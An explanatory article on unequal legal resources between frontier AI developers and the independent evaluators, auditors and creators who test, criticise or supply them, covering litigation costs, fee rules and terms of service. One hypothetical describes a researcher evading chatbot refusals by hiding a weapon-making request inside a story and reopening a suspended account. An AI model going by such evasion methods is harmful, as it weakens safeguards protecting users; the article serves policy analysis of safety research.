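# Unequal legal resources between large AI developers and the smaller parties who test, audit, criticise or supply them

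## What is litigation asymmetry in AI, and whom does it affect?

Litigation asymmetry is a difference between two parties in money, information and experience that affects how a legal dispute between them starts, runs or ends. Scholars have studied it for decades in disputes between insurers and accident victims, landlords and tenants, and car makers and dealers. In artificial intelligence, the stronger party is usually a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The weaker parties are people and small organisations who test those models, audit or criticise the companies, compete with them, or own the books, pictures and code used in training.

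Some of these people find safety problems that the developer missed or kept quiet about, so a legal threat that stops them can leave a flaw unreported. This is the main reason the subject belongs to AI safety. The smaller party may still be wrong, however, and if it loses with a weak claim, it might well have lost to a poorer opponent too.

### The smaller parties

Independent evaluators are people or organisations outside the developer who test a model, with or without permission. Those without permission are more exposed. They typically open an ordinary account and start red teaming, which means attacking the system or provoking bad behaviour to find its flaws. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), developers often claim in their documentation to support independent research but do not state when testing would stay within the usage policy. The risk of losing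 an account may deter many researchers, because they also need it for other work. The same paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax and many researchers as still tentative about testing its models, so a company can deter people without punishing many of them.

Independent auditors examine a developer's models or safety practices under a contract with the developer. The contract gives them access to internal material but sets the terms of that access. Watchdog groups, which lack such access, compare companies' public promises with what the companies do and report the discrepancies to regulators and the press.

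Startups and data creators are a different case. Startups give customers an alternative to the large developers, and some build the tools that others use for testing. Data creators (authors, artists, musicians, programmers) contribute to accountability mostly as a by-product, when a lawsuit forces a company to disclose where its training data came from. Both groups often sue for their own interest, which is legitimate, but a claim for unpaid royalties doesn't test whether an AI system is safe.

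One person can also belong to several of these groups. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* cites an artist whose own testing showed that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". That artist was both an evaluator and a data creator.

### Claimant, defendant or outsider

What a smaller party stands to lose depends a good deal on whether it sues or is sued. A claimant, such as a novelist who sues over training data, chooses when to file and can drop the case, but has to prove it. An evaluator whom a developer sues for breaking its terms of service, the contract every user accepts, does not choose when the case begins and must respond or risk losing by default.

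The remaining position, which is easier to overlook, is that of an outsider who has no stake in the lawsuit but receives a third-party subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party. A small nonprofit might have to search years of email for a case between two companies. It has no claim to win, so at best it ends up no worse off than before.

A developer can close an evaluator's account without going to court, so an evaluator who wants a court to restore access has to sue and take on the burdens of a claimant.

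### How a US civil suit runs

Suppose an illustrator believes that a developer trained an image model on her pictures without permission. Copyright is federal law, so she sues in federal court. (A contract dispute usually gets there only if the parties live in different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.) She files a complaint, which sets out what the developer did and what she wants: money, an injunction ordering the developer to do or stop doing something, or a declaration of each side's rights. She must then have the complaint delivered to the developer, which is called service. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that there is a filing fee, which the court can waive for someone unable to pay. Lawyers are the main expense. Under the American rule, each side in a US court pays its own lawyers by default, whoever wins. Copyright law lets the judge order the loser to pay the winner's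 reasonable fees instead, but any such order comes at the end of the case, and if the illustrator loses, she could have to pay the developer's fees.

The developer generally has 21 days to answer. Before answering, it can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at once. A U.S. Courts guide for journalists lists the usual grounds: the court lacks authority over the case, the developer was not properly served, the complaint does not describe a legal wrong, or the claimant lacks standing, meaning she cannot show a connection to the matter and harm from it. Winning at this stage is attractive to a developer because it may not yet have had to hand over internal documents.

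If the motion fails, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers question witnesses under oath in depositions. Discovery can help the illustrator a lot, because the developer knows what went into the training set and she may not. But it is slow, heavy work, and she has to produce her own records and answer questions too. This is also when the parties send third-party subpoenas.

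After discovery, one or both sides often ask for summary judgment. The judge can grant it if no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. Granting it in full ends the case. Otherwise the case can go to trial, where the illustrator must show that her version is more likely than not to be true. A civil jury has six to twelve members, who must all agree unless the parties accept a less than unanimous verdict. The Congressional Research Service (2019) put the median time from filing to trial in US civil cases at 27 months.

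The loser can appeal, but appeals usually fail. Songer, Sheehan and Haire found in *Do the “Haves” Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999) that federal appeals courts affirmed 72% of the decisions in their data from 1925 to 1988.

Very few disputes reach a verdict. Most civil cases settle, which the parties can do at any time, even while the jury is deliberating. Motions and depositions therefore also serve to change the terms each side will accept. A party that can clearly afford the next stage has a stronger bargaining position than one that can't.

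### Repeat players and one-shotters

The best-known account of who benefits from this system is *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* by the American legal scholar Marc Galanter (1974), which starts with the parties and works back to the rules. A "one-shotter" goes to court only occasionally, like a person hurt in a car accident. A "repeat player", like that person's insurer, fights many similar cases over time. In its ideal form, a repeat player expects more litigation, has little at stake in any single case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shotter cannot manage a claim rationally, because it is either so large relative to the person's means that losing would be a disaster or so small that enforcing it would cost more than it could bring in. One of Galanter's examples of someone with a claim too small to enforce is the holder of performing rights, whose position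 is similar to that of a single illustrator whose pictures are among millions of others.

Galanter listed nine advantages of repeat play, and several of them are mainly about cost. A company that has fought the same kind of case before already has the specialists and the research, so each new case is cheap to start. Before any dispute arises, the company also writes the form contract that governs the relationship, such as its terms of service.

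A party with many cases can also take more risks than a party with only one. An insurer with thousands of claims can risk losing a trial because it can make the money back on later claims. An accident victim with one claim will tend to avoid the worst outcome, often by accepting a lower but certain settlement.

Galanter's most original point is that repeat players can shape the rules. A court's decision settles a dispute and can also influence later ones, as precedent. A one-shotter has little reason to care about precedent, but a repeat player can accept a worse result in one case to get better rules for later ones. It settles the cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fights those likely to produce a good one. Galanter borrowed an example from research on American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a federal good-faith law. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000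 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidelines for the future. Dealers mostly wanted money, so manufacturers could settle the cases where the facts favoured the dealer and let the courts decide the rest. Galanter expected precedent to favour repeat players over time, even if every judge were impartial.

This description fits AI quite well where evaluators and small creators are concerned. A developer that faces a run of similar copyright suits can plan across all of them. The condition that fits worst is that each case has low stakes for the developer. When many authors sue together, the sum can be very large even for a frontier developer (Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion), so the developer can't treat the case as just one of many.

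Galanter also saw an advantage for one-shotters who expect no further dealings with their opponent, because they can fight as hard as possible without fear of reprisal. A novelist suing an AI company has that freedom, but an evaluator who needs the same company's model for next month's experiment does not. The evaluator probably has the worst of both positions, because they have only a one-shotter's budget and, like a long-term partner, have reasons to keep quiet.

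### Does the theory hold up in court?

Galanter called his own claims speculative, and others have since tried to test them. Songer and colleagues took a random sample of published decisions from every federal appeals circuit for each year of their period. They sorted the parties into classes, chiefly individuals, businesses, state or local governments and the federal government, and assumed that litigation strength rises in that order. A plain count of wins would mislead, because appeals courts mostly affirm and so favour whichever party is defending the earlier result. They used an index called net advantage instead:

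net advantage = a party's success rate when it appeals − its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it

Individuals won 26.1% of their own appeals, while opponents who appealed against them won 38.7%, giving individuals a net advantage of −12.6 points. The federal government had a net advantage of +25.6 points. In cases between the two, the federal government led individuals by 34.5 points.

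Businesses led individuals by only 6.3 points in the comparison closest to a developer facing an evaluator or an author. That lead varied widely, reaching 33.6 points in 1937–1945 and reversing in 1961–1969, when individuals led by 6.4. In the statistical model, each step up in the appellant's class multiplied the odds of winning by 1.39. The judges' politics also mattered, as a panel whose majority came from the party more likely to favour the appellant multiplied the odds by 1.61. The category "business" covers everything from a corner shop to a multinational, so we can infer little from these figures about how a startup would fare against a giant.

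Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, went further and argued that nobody had yet shown that repeat play matters. Repeat players in these studies also tend to be rich, powerful or part of the government, and the data cannot separate the effect of experience from the effects of these other advantages. Government lawyers, for example, might win more appeals because they have too many cases to appeal them all and drop the weak ones. This is a serious problem for Galanter's explanation. It matters less for concerns about AI developers, who have both money and experience, but it affects whether a remedy should supply money, experience or both.

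Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, combined case data with interviews with about 60 appeals judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers and that these lawyers independently contribute to their success. If so, a smaller party that finds an excellent lawyer can close some of the gap. Khan (2015), however, in *‘To Have and Have Not’*, matched early American civil court records to the wealth of the people involved and found that repeat players were richer, but outcomes did not depend on wealth. Many of those suits were about debts, which differ greatly from disputes over training data.

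This research as a whole supports the fairly weak claim that companies do somewhat better than individuals in court judgments, on average, for reasons that remain in dispute. But it covers only disputes that a judge decided, and if Galanter was right, much of the advantage takes effect before that point. He suggested in a footnote that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up.

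### What evidence would look like

Direct evidence of the asymmetry would consist of good claims that people drop or never file, research that nobody does, and settlements for less than the claim was worth. All three are hard to observe.

Claims that are never filed leave no court record, and when a claimant files a claim and then drops it, the record rarely shows whether they ran out of money or realised that the case was poor. Settlements are even harder to interpret. The fact that a case settled is often not public, according to U.S. Courts, and the terms and the amount may stay private as well. A researcher who knew the amount would still need to know what the claim was worth on its merits, which the settlement left undecided. Glover argues in *The Federal Rules of Civil Settlement* that US procedure does too little to keep settlements in line with the merits, since its designers built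 it around trials, which now almost never happen.

Settlement also distorts the evidence in published rulings. Albiston, in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, studied court opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a US law that gives workers a right to leave. Employers tend to settle the cases they would lose, so workers who succeed this way are missing from the published opinions, which make workers' rights look weaker than they were in practice. Lempert doubted that employers planned this. Whether or not they did, a reader who counts only published AI rulings could make a similar mistake by missing creators who won good settlements or those who took bad ones.

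The hardest effect to measure is the research that people avoid for fear of having their accounts suspended. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* relies partly on themes from discussions among its authors and their colleagues, who have a direct interest in better protection. These discussions are decent evidence that the fear exists, but they don't reliably show how much testing it has prevented. Comparing models might give a better estimate. Researchers can download Meta's Llama models and attack them on their own machines, with no account to lose. If fear of suspension matters much, such models should attract more adversarial testing than equally capable ones that require an account. Some of the difference would still come from convenience, because a researcher with the weights can run experiments that no account allows.

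## How does a larger legal budget change the result of a dispute?

One way to see what money does in a lawsuit is to compare what a claimant expects to win with what it expects to spend. Suppose a claimant has probability p of winning damages D, and its own lawyers and experts cost c. Under the American rule the claimant pays c whatever happens, so the average gain from suing is

pD − c

English courts normally make the loser pay most of the winner's costs too. If the opponent spends k and the loser pays everything, a claimant who wins keeps all of D, while one who loses pays both bills:

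pD − (1 − p)(c + k)

A third possibility is that a winning claimant recovers its costs and a losing claimant pays only its own, which is roughly how US civil-rights suits work. The average gain is then

pD − (1 − p)c

If the result is below zero, the suit isn't worth bringing for the money alone.

### One book under three rules

Under US law, an author who registered the copyright in one book and believes that a developer wilfully copied it can ask for statutory damages of up to $150,000 without proving any loss. In this example, she would get the full $150,000 if she won, her chance of winning is 0.5, and each side would spend $1 million from complaint to appeal.

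| Rule | If she wins | If she loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rule | −$850,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$925,000 |
| Loser pays | +$150,000 | −$2,000,000 | −$925,000 |
| Only a winning claimant recovers costs | +$150,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$425,000 |

Under the American rule, the author loses money even if she wins. Her average result is the same under loser-pays, but only because the odds are even and both sides spend the same. In general, switching to loser-pays changes a claimant's average result by pc − (1 − p)k, where p is the claimant's chance of winning, c is the claimant's legal costs and k is the other side's. The switch therefore helps people with strong claims and hurts people with weak ones. If the author's chance of winning were 0.8, it would cut her average loss from $880,000 to $280,000. If her chance were 0.2, it would increase her average loss from $970,000 to $1.57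 million.

The opponent's budget also matters under a loser-pays rule. If the developer spent $3 million and the author spent $1 million, she would need a better than 75% chance of winning for the rule to help her, because if she lost she would have to pay the developer's legal bill as well as her own.

No rule makes this suit pay on average, and the reason is the assumed price of $1 million a side.

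### What litigation costs

That price is far too high for a typical small copyright case. The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA)'s *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025) asked US practitioners for the total cost of cases at different stages. The table shows their median answers for 2024 and includes trade-secret suits because these are common between technology companies.

| Amount at risk | Copyright, to the end of discovery and motions | Copyright, to the end of trial and any appeal | Trade secrets, to the end of trial and any appeal |
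|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | $105,000 | $125,000 | $275,000 |
| $1 million to under $10 million | $250,000 | $350,000 | $925,000 |
| $10 million to under $25 million | $350,000 | $450,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $25 million or more | $325,000 | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |

If both the author and the developer spend $125,000, her average result is −$50,000 under the American rule and under loser-pays, and +$12,500 if only a winning claimant recovers costs. So at a realistic price for a small case, whether a claim with a 50% chance of winning is worth bringing can depend on the fee rule. Assuming that both sides spend about the same also seems reasonable for ordinary cases, since 57% of the lawyers who answered that question said bringing a copyright suit costs about as much as defending one.

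Legal costs rise much more slowly than the amount in dispute. The author's $125,000 in costs is 83% of what she could win, but $600,000 in costs is at most 2.4% of a $25 million claim. This hurts small claimants even when their opponent is no richer than they are.

The survey is a weak guide to the cost of a dispute with a frontier developer, though. Only 34 people gave copyright costs, and the median for the largest cases fell from $6.75 million in the 2020 figures to $600,000 in the 2024 ones, which is unlikely to reflect a real change in prices. In the smallest and largest classes, the averages are also about twice the medians, so a few cases cost far more than the rest. Of the respondents who reported their firm's size, 40% worked with five or fewer intellectual-property lawyers and patent agents, and OpenAI or Google would not normally hire a practice like that for a major case.

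The New York Times Company's spending is a better guide to the top of the range. The company sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 over the copying of its journalism. Its annual report for 2025 separately lists generative-AI litigation costs of $10.8 million in 2024 and $13.3 million in 2025. The New York Times Company (2026) reported another $4.2 million for the first quarter of 2026. The second quarter added $4.6 million, according to PPC Land's *New York Times digital ad revenue gains 20.7% to $114 million* (2026). The third quarter added $3.8 million, according to *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*, a report in the Japanese trade press by 久遠 (2026).

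That makes about $36.7 million by the end of September 2026, roughly 60 times the survey's median for its largest copyright cases. Spending is also rising, as the third-quarter figure a year earlier was $2.4 million, according to TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time*. The total covers more than one lawsuit, because the company also sued the AI search company Perplexity in December 2025.

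The New York Times can afford its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Its litigation costs were about 0.5% of its revenue both in 2025 and in the third quarter of 2026. *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026) put revenue for that quarter at $768.5 million and net income at $97.4 million. The company seems to have enough money to keep going until a court decides, and it doesn't need to match what OpenAI and Microsoft can spend. Very few authors, and probably no independent evaluators, could pay even one quarter of its bill.

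### Why the average can mislead

The same arithmetic applies to a potential defendant. Suppose a researcher has found a way to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions and is deciding whether to publish. If there is a 1% chance that the developer sues, and defending the case would cost $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000, which sounds bearable for an important finding.

The average cost is $5,000 per researcher, but out of a hundred such researchers, ninety-nine pay nothing and one gets a bill for $500,000. If that person has $550,000 in savings and home equity, the bill takes nearly all of it. Economists often model aversion to risk by assuming that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, the researcher would pay up to about $13,000 to avoid the risk, well over twice its average cost. A company with $1 billion would pay up to about $5,001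 to avoid the same risk.

A researcher with less than $500,000 can't afford the full defence. The realistic risk is that they give in early, perhaps by withdrawing the paper and promising not to test the product again, even if a court would have rejected the claim. Winning might not help much either, because under the American rule a successful defendant usually still pays for their own defence.

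This is why insurance and tolerance for risk can matter more than the average. If a thousand researchers each paid $5,000 into a fund, it would hold $5 million, enough to pay for the ten defences they should expect to need. A university that agrees to defend its staff offers similar protection. But an insurer would have to charge more than $5,000, both to cover its own costs and because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often developers will sue (the 1% is only an assumption). Liability policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and breach of contract. Testing that knowingly departs from a developer's terms of service could fall under either exclusion, so a researcher might buy a policy that doesn't cover the most likely suit.

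A modest expected cost might also stop publication because most of the benefit of reporting a flaw goes to the model's users and the public, while the researcher bears all the legal risk. A finding could easily be worth far more than $5,000 to society but less than that to the researcher.

A frontier developer can base its decisions in a small case on the average outcome it expects, but when the possible damages run into billions, it too has a reason to pay to avoid the risk.

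### How spending changes a case

So far, p and c have been fixed numbers. In practice, each side's spending affects both, because a party can pay for work that lowers its opponent's chance of winning or raises its opponent's costs.

For a small claim, raising the other side's costs is usually more effective than reducing its chance of winning. If the developer's lawyers cut an author's chance of winning $150,000 by ten percentage points, her expected gain falls by $15,000. If they file a motion that takes her lawyer 50 hours to answer, she loses $23,000 for certain, at the average rate of $460 an hour that firms reported to AIPLA. For a $1.5 billion claim, ten percentage points are worth $150 million. No plausible number of motions would cost the claimants nearly that much, so the developer has to spend its money on persuading the court.

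Motions can also take a long time to resolve. OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court in February and March 2024 to dismiss parts of the Times's suit, and the court ruled more than a year later, on March 26, 2025. It dismissed the unfair-competition claim, and it dismissed the claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act but let the Times rewrite them. The other disputed claims went forward. The motions partly succeeded, so it would be unfair to call them mere delay, but a claimant who could fund only a year of litigation would have run out of money before learning which claims had survived.

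Delay hurts some claimants more than others. An author who wins damages late still gets the money, but an evaluator who sues to regain access to a model may win after the developer has retired it, when the judgment is nearly useless for the research. Delay can also hurt developers. An unresolved suit can worry investors and customers, and a company that keeps using disputed material in the meantime may add to the damages.

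The survey's median cost for a copyright suit with under $1 million at risk is $8,750 through initial case management, $105,000 through discovery and motions, and $125,000 through trial and appeal. About three quarters of the expense goes on discovery and the motions around it, though subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate. An author with even odds of winning $150,000 expects $75,000, so a $125,000 suit isn't worth starting under the American rule. But if she has reached the end of discovery, only about $20,000 of cost remains, and it makes sense to carry on. A developer that wants her to quit therefore has most to gain from pressure early in the case.

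A richer party can make broad requests for documents, take many depositions and contest each request from the other side. In the Times case, the two sides have fought at length over discovery. US federal rules set some limits. A party normally needs the court's permission or the other side's agreement to take more than ten depositions, and judges must keep discovery in proportion to the case, taking account of the parties' resources. The burden of producing documents also falls mainly on whoever has them. In a training-data case that is the developer, so discovery can let a small claimant impose costs on a large company.

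Spending by both sides partly cancels out when they come to negotiate. Under the American rule, a claimant who cares only about the average should accept any offer above pD − c, and the defendant should pay anything below pD + k. Halfway between the two is

pD + (k − c)/2

If both sides' costs go up by $100,000, the halfway point doesn't move. If the developer makes requests that cost it $20,000 and cost the claimant $100,000 to answer, the halfway point falls by $40,000. A party gains in bargaining by imposing more cost than it bears. This assumes that the claimant would go to trial. If her costs (c) are greater than her expected award (pD), or if she has run out of money, the developer can safely offer almost nothing.

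Expert witnesses are harder to do without. In a training-data suit, someone may have to explain to the court how a model was trained, what it can reproduce and how much money the copying made or cost. If a claimant can't pay for a good expert, the court may never properly understand a true claim. Spending on experts affects the odds of winning directly, much as better lawyers did in the appeals that Szmer and colleagues studied. But going from no expert to one competent expert probably helps far more than going from three to six.

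A large budget also lets a company choose its cases, as Galanter described. Suppose a developer expects a thousand claims for $150,000 each, and a bad precedent in the first would raise every other claimant's chance of winning by ten percentage points. That precedent would cost the developer about $15 million on average, so it could sensibly spend $5 million defending the first claim if its case was strong enough to make a good precedent. If its case was weak, it could pay the $150,000 in full and still be better off than if it risked the bad precedent. An author with one claim would be foolish to match the $5 million. A large publisher or an authors' organisation also cares about later cases, so it may want a precedent as much as the developer does.

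### Who pays the lawyers in a copyright suit

The rule behind fee orders in copyright cases is section 505 of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 505), which leaves the decision to the judge. The Supreme Court held in *Fogerty v. Fantasy* (1994) that courts must apply the same standard to winning claimants and winning defendants, and in *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2016) it told them to give substantial weight to whether the loser's position was reasonable. This puts copyright somewhere between the American rule and loser-pays. If the winner has a chance q of getting its fees, the claimant's average gain is

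pD − c + q[pc − (1 − p)k]

Suppose the author has a strong claim (p = 0.8) and each side spends $125,000. With no chance of recovering fees, she would lose $5,000 on average. If q is 0.5, she would gain $32,500 on average. Section 505 can therefore make a strong small claim worth bringing, and a lawyer might take such a case partly in the hope of a fee award.

US courts are still working out when AI training counts as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, so both sides in AI copyright cases often have reasonable arguments. A court may therefore decline to make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. This lowers the risk that an author who loses will owe the developer's fees, but it also gives her lawyer less reason to count on a fee award if she wins.

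A US copyright owner generally cannot claim statutory damages or lawyers' fees for infringement that began before the work was registered, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication. An illustrator who registered her pictures only after finding them in a training set would usually have to prove her actual loss, which might be no more than a small licence fee, and pay her own lawyer out of that amount.

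Section 505 doesn't apply when a developer sues an evaluator for breach of contract. Under the American rule, each side then pays its own legal fees unless the contract or another law provides otherwise.

### Contingency fees need a large claim

A claimant with no money can sometimes hire a lawyer on a contingency fee. The lawyer takes a share of any recovery, often about a third, and gets nothing if the case fails. Because the lawyer bears the risk of losing and spreads it over many cases, the client gets some of the advantages of a party that litigates often.

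A lawyer who is paid a share of the damages has to cover the cost of the case from that share. The case breaks even only if the lawyer's share of the damages, multiplied by the chance of winning, is at least equal to the cost. With a one-third share and even odds, a case that costs $1 million to run needs damages of $6 million, which means 40 books at the maximum of $150,000 each. Courts can award far less, and at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, the same case would need 8,000 books.

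A class action, in which a few named claimants represent everyone with the same kind of claim, can make small claims worth bringing. Proving how a developer copied 100,000 books in the same way costs little more than proving how it copied one, so the amount at stake, D, grows far faster than the cost of the case, c. People whose claims are too small to pursue alone can therefore end up with excellent lawyers, and lawyers' fees became a separate issue in the Anthropic settlement. Class actions work best when the developer did the same thing to everyone. If each claimant's facts differ, the court may refuse to let the case proceed as a class action, leaving claimants with cases that cost too much to bring alone.

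Contingency fees help evaluators and critics much less. A defendant usually wins no money to share with a lawyer, and an order restoring a researcher's account brings in none. Evaluators and critics therefore need a lawyer who will work for free, an employer or insurer who will pay, or outside funding.

### What developers' terms add

Terms of service can change these sums before a dispute starts. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for people outside Europe required binding arbitration for most disputes, meaning that a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. They also barred class actions and capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. New users could opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms had a similar cap, based on six months of payments,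 but sent disputes to courts in San Francisco. Google's 2024 general terms also sent disputes to courts, in its home county of Santa Clara.

The cap may matter most. An evaluator who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has paid $240 in a year, so under OpenAI's terms D is at most $240, however much research a wrongful suspension destroyed. Paying a lawyer to recover that is not worthwhile at any value of p. The cap does not limit what the user might owe OpenAI. The terms also let either side seek a court order to stop misuse of the service or infringement of intellectual property, but the developer is much more likely to want one. Some laws override parts of these clauses, particularly for consumers, so a court may not enforce a cap in full.

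Arbitration on its own is less clearly bad for the smaller party. In the AIPLA survey, 64% of respondents said that arbitration costs less than litigation, and 5% said that it costs more. The usual objections are that it is private, sets no precedent and allows little appeal. A class waiver does more damage to a small claim because it rules out the class action that would have made a contingency fee possible. The Supreme Court upheld such waivers in consumer arbitration clauses in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Lawyers responded with mass arbitration, filing thousands of individual claims at once so that the company faces large arbitration fees. OpenAI prepared for this in its terms by grouping similar claims into batches.

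These clauses bind people who accept them, including ordinary users and evaluators who open an account. Businesses that buy access to a model usually accept separate commercial terms. An author whose book a developer copied without asking normally hasn't accepted any such clause, so she can go to court, join a class and claim full statutory damages. If she also has a chatbot account, the developer could argue that its clause covers her copyright claim, but she would have a good answer, because copying her book for training had nothing to do with her use of the chatbot.

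## Can an AI company stop or punish people who test its models without permission?

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts the developer's terms, and red teaming often breaks them. Suppose a researcher pays $20 a month for a public chatbot and sends it 5,000 prompts over a few weeks, mostly by script. In half of them she tries to get past its refusals, for instance by hiding a request for weapon-making instructions inside a story. In the other half she asks it to rank job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, to see whether it favours some ethnic groups. She publishes the results with sample answers. The developer closes her account, and she opens another with a different email address to check whether the flaws are still there.

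The developer could stop at the suspension, or it could also sue her for breach of contract or under either of two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids accessing computers without authorisation, and Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

### Closing the account

A developer can close an account without first proving anything in court. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow suspension whenever OpenAI determines that a user has broken the rules or could cause risk or harm to the company or anyone else. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) let the company, formerly called xAI, cut off users of its chatbot Grok at its "sole discretion", without notice or refund. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) give users more protection. They allow suspension for a material or repeated breach, or for conduct that causes harm or liability.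 Google promises notice, a reason and a chance to respond where reasonably possible, unless that would cause harm or compromise an investigation.

All three companies accept appeals but decide them internally. Liability caps like OpenAI's leave a researcher little reason to sue over a wrongful suspension. Google's cap is $200 or a year's fees, whichever is greater.

A company can stop a researcher's testing by suspending her account, but she can still publish the results she already has. Without the account, she cannot check whether the developer fixed the flaw, run another experiment for reviewers, or continue unrelated work that relied on the same account. She could borrow a colleague's account, but some terms also forbid helping another person to break the rules. Closing an account costs the company almost nothing, attracts little attention and is easy to reverse.

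### What the terms forbid

The table compares the consumer terms of four developers. It also draws on Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), still in force in mid-2026, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

| Developer | Getting past safeguards | Reverse engineering | Automated querying | Building models | Research exception in these terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No user may "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Not allowed, unless the law protects it | No user may "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | No use of output for models that "compete with OpenAI" | None |
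| Anthropic | No "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" | Not allowed, unless the law protects it | Only with an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission | No products that "compete with our Services" | None |
| Google | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" | Not allowed for extracting trade secrets or other proprietary information, unless the law protects it | Not allowed where a page's machine-readable instructions forbid it | No use of AI output to develop machine-learning models | Google's own "safety and bug testing programs" |
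| SpaceXSI | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | Not allowed, unless the law protects it | Not allowed without authorisation | No models that "compete with SpaceXSI" | An "official Red Team" or "official written consent" |

Only Google and SpaceXSI have an exception for testers, and both exceptions require the company's agreement, so neither protects someone who tests without permission.

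A few clauses could prohibit research that nobody would call an attack. Anthropic forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms", which could include publishing an accurate paper about a serious flaw. Google's rule on building models applies even if the new model doesn't compete with Google's, so a researcher would break it by training a small model on Gemini's answers to recognise harmful ones.

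The terms that apply to the researcher also depend on how she connects. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate business terms for their APIs, the interfaces through which other software queries a model. Scripts are normal there, but OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, the business contract, also prohibits bypassing "safety mitigations". A model reached through an API may lack the public chatbot's extra filters and instructions, so she can't rely on the API to learn what ordinary users see. Similarly, people who use Grok on the social network X are under X's terms instead of SpaceXSI's. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's 2026 terms list jailbreaking and prompt injection as misuse, which the 2024 terms did not.

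Testers who run Meta's Llama models on their own machines have no account to lose, but they are still bound by a contract. The Llama 4 policy, in a copy kept by the licence database AboutCode, forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a ban on automated access to Meta's online products "without our prior permission". Companies evidently still want to hear about flaws that their terms forbid people to look for. Meta runs a page for reporting risky content that its models generate, and xAI, before its change of name, gave an email address for reports of jailbreaks.

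### The 2024 comparison and what has changed

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney, Cohere and Inflection. All of their terms except Cohere's prohibited much of the published work on model flaws, such as jailbreaks. Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing if the tester reported any harmful output immediately. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when enforcing the rules against them, and the paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue some security researchers but kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI expanded its own promise to cover "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper.

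Appeals have since become more common, and Google, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all mention an appeal in their terms, but the restrictions remain. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and concluded that they would prohibit research into how easily users can breach a model's guardrails. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), stated that no major developer comprehensively protected outside testers. The brief relied on the seven-company review and shares several authors with it, so it adds little independent evidence.

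### Suing for breach of contract

California law governs OpenAI's and Google's terms. A company suing for breach must show that a contract existed, that the company did what the contract required, that the user broke the contract, and that the breach caused a loss. The first three would probably be easy to show here, because the researcher clicked to accept the terms, the chatbot worked, and she bypassed safeguards she had agreed not to bypass.

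The developer would find it hard to prove a loss. Her subscription paid for her use of the chatbot, and answering a few thousand extra prompts might cost the developer tens of dollars in computing. California doesn't allow punitive damages for breach of contract. Any serious harm to the company would come from customers reading the paper, and US courts are wary of compensating a company for true statements about it.

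The best-known example is *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999). Television reporters used false CVs to get jobs in Food Lion's supermarkets and secretly filmed unsafe food handling. Food Lion sued over how the reporters had got in, without claiming that the broadcast was false, and a jury awarded it more than $5.5 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. The appeals court cut the award to $2, because Food Lion could not recover for damage to its reputation without meeting the much harder test for defamation. The case concerned trespass and disloyalty by employees, and a California court wouldn't have to follow it, but the same reasoning fits a researcher who broke a usage policy to get a true result.

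The company could also ask for an injunction. A court might well order the researcher to stop testing the chatbot, but it would be much less likely to forbid her to publish, because the First Amendment makes it very hard to justify banning speech in advance.

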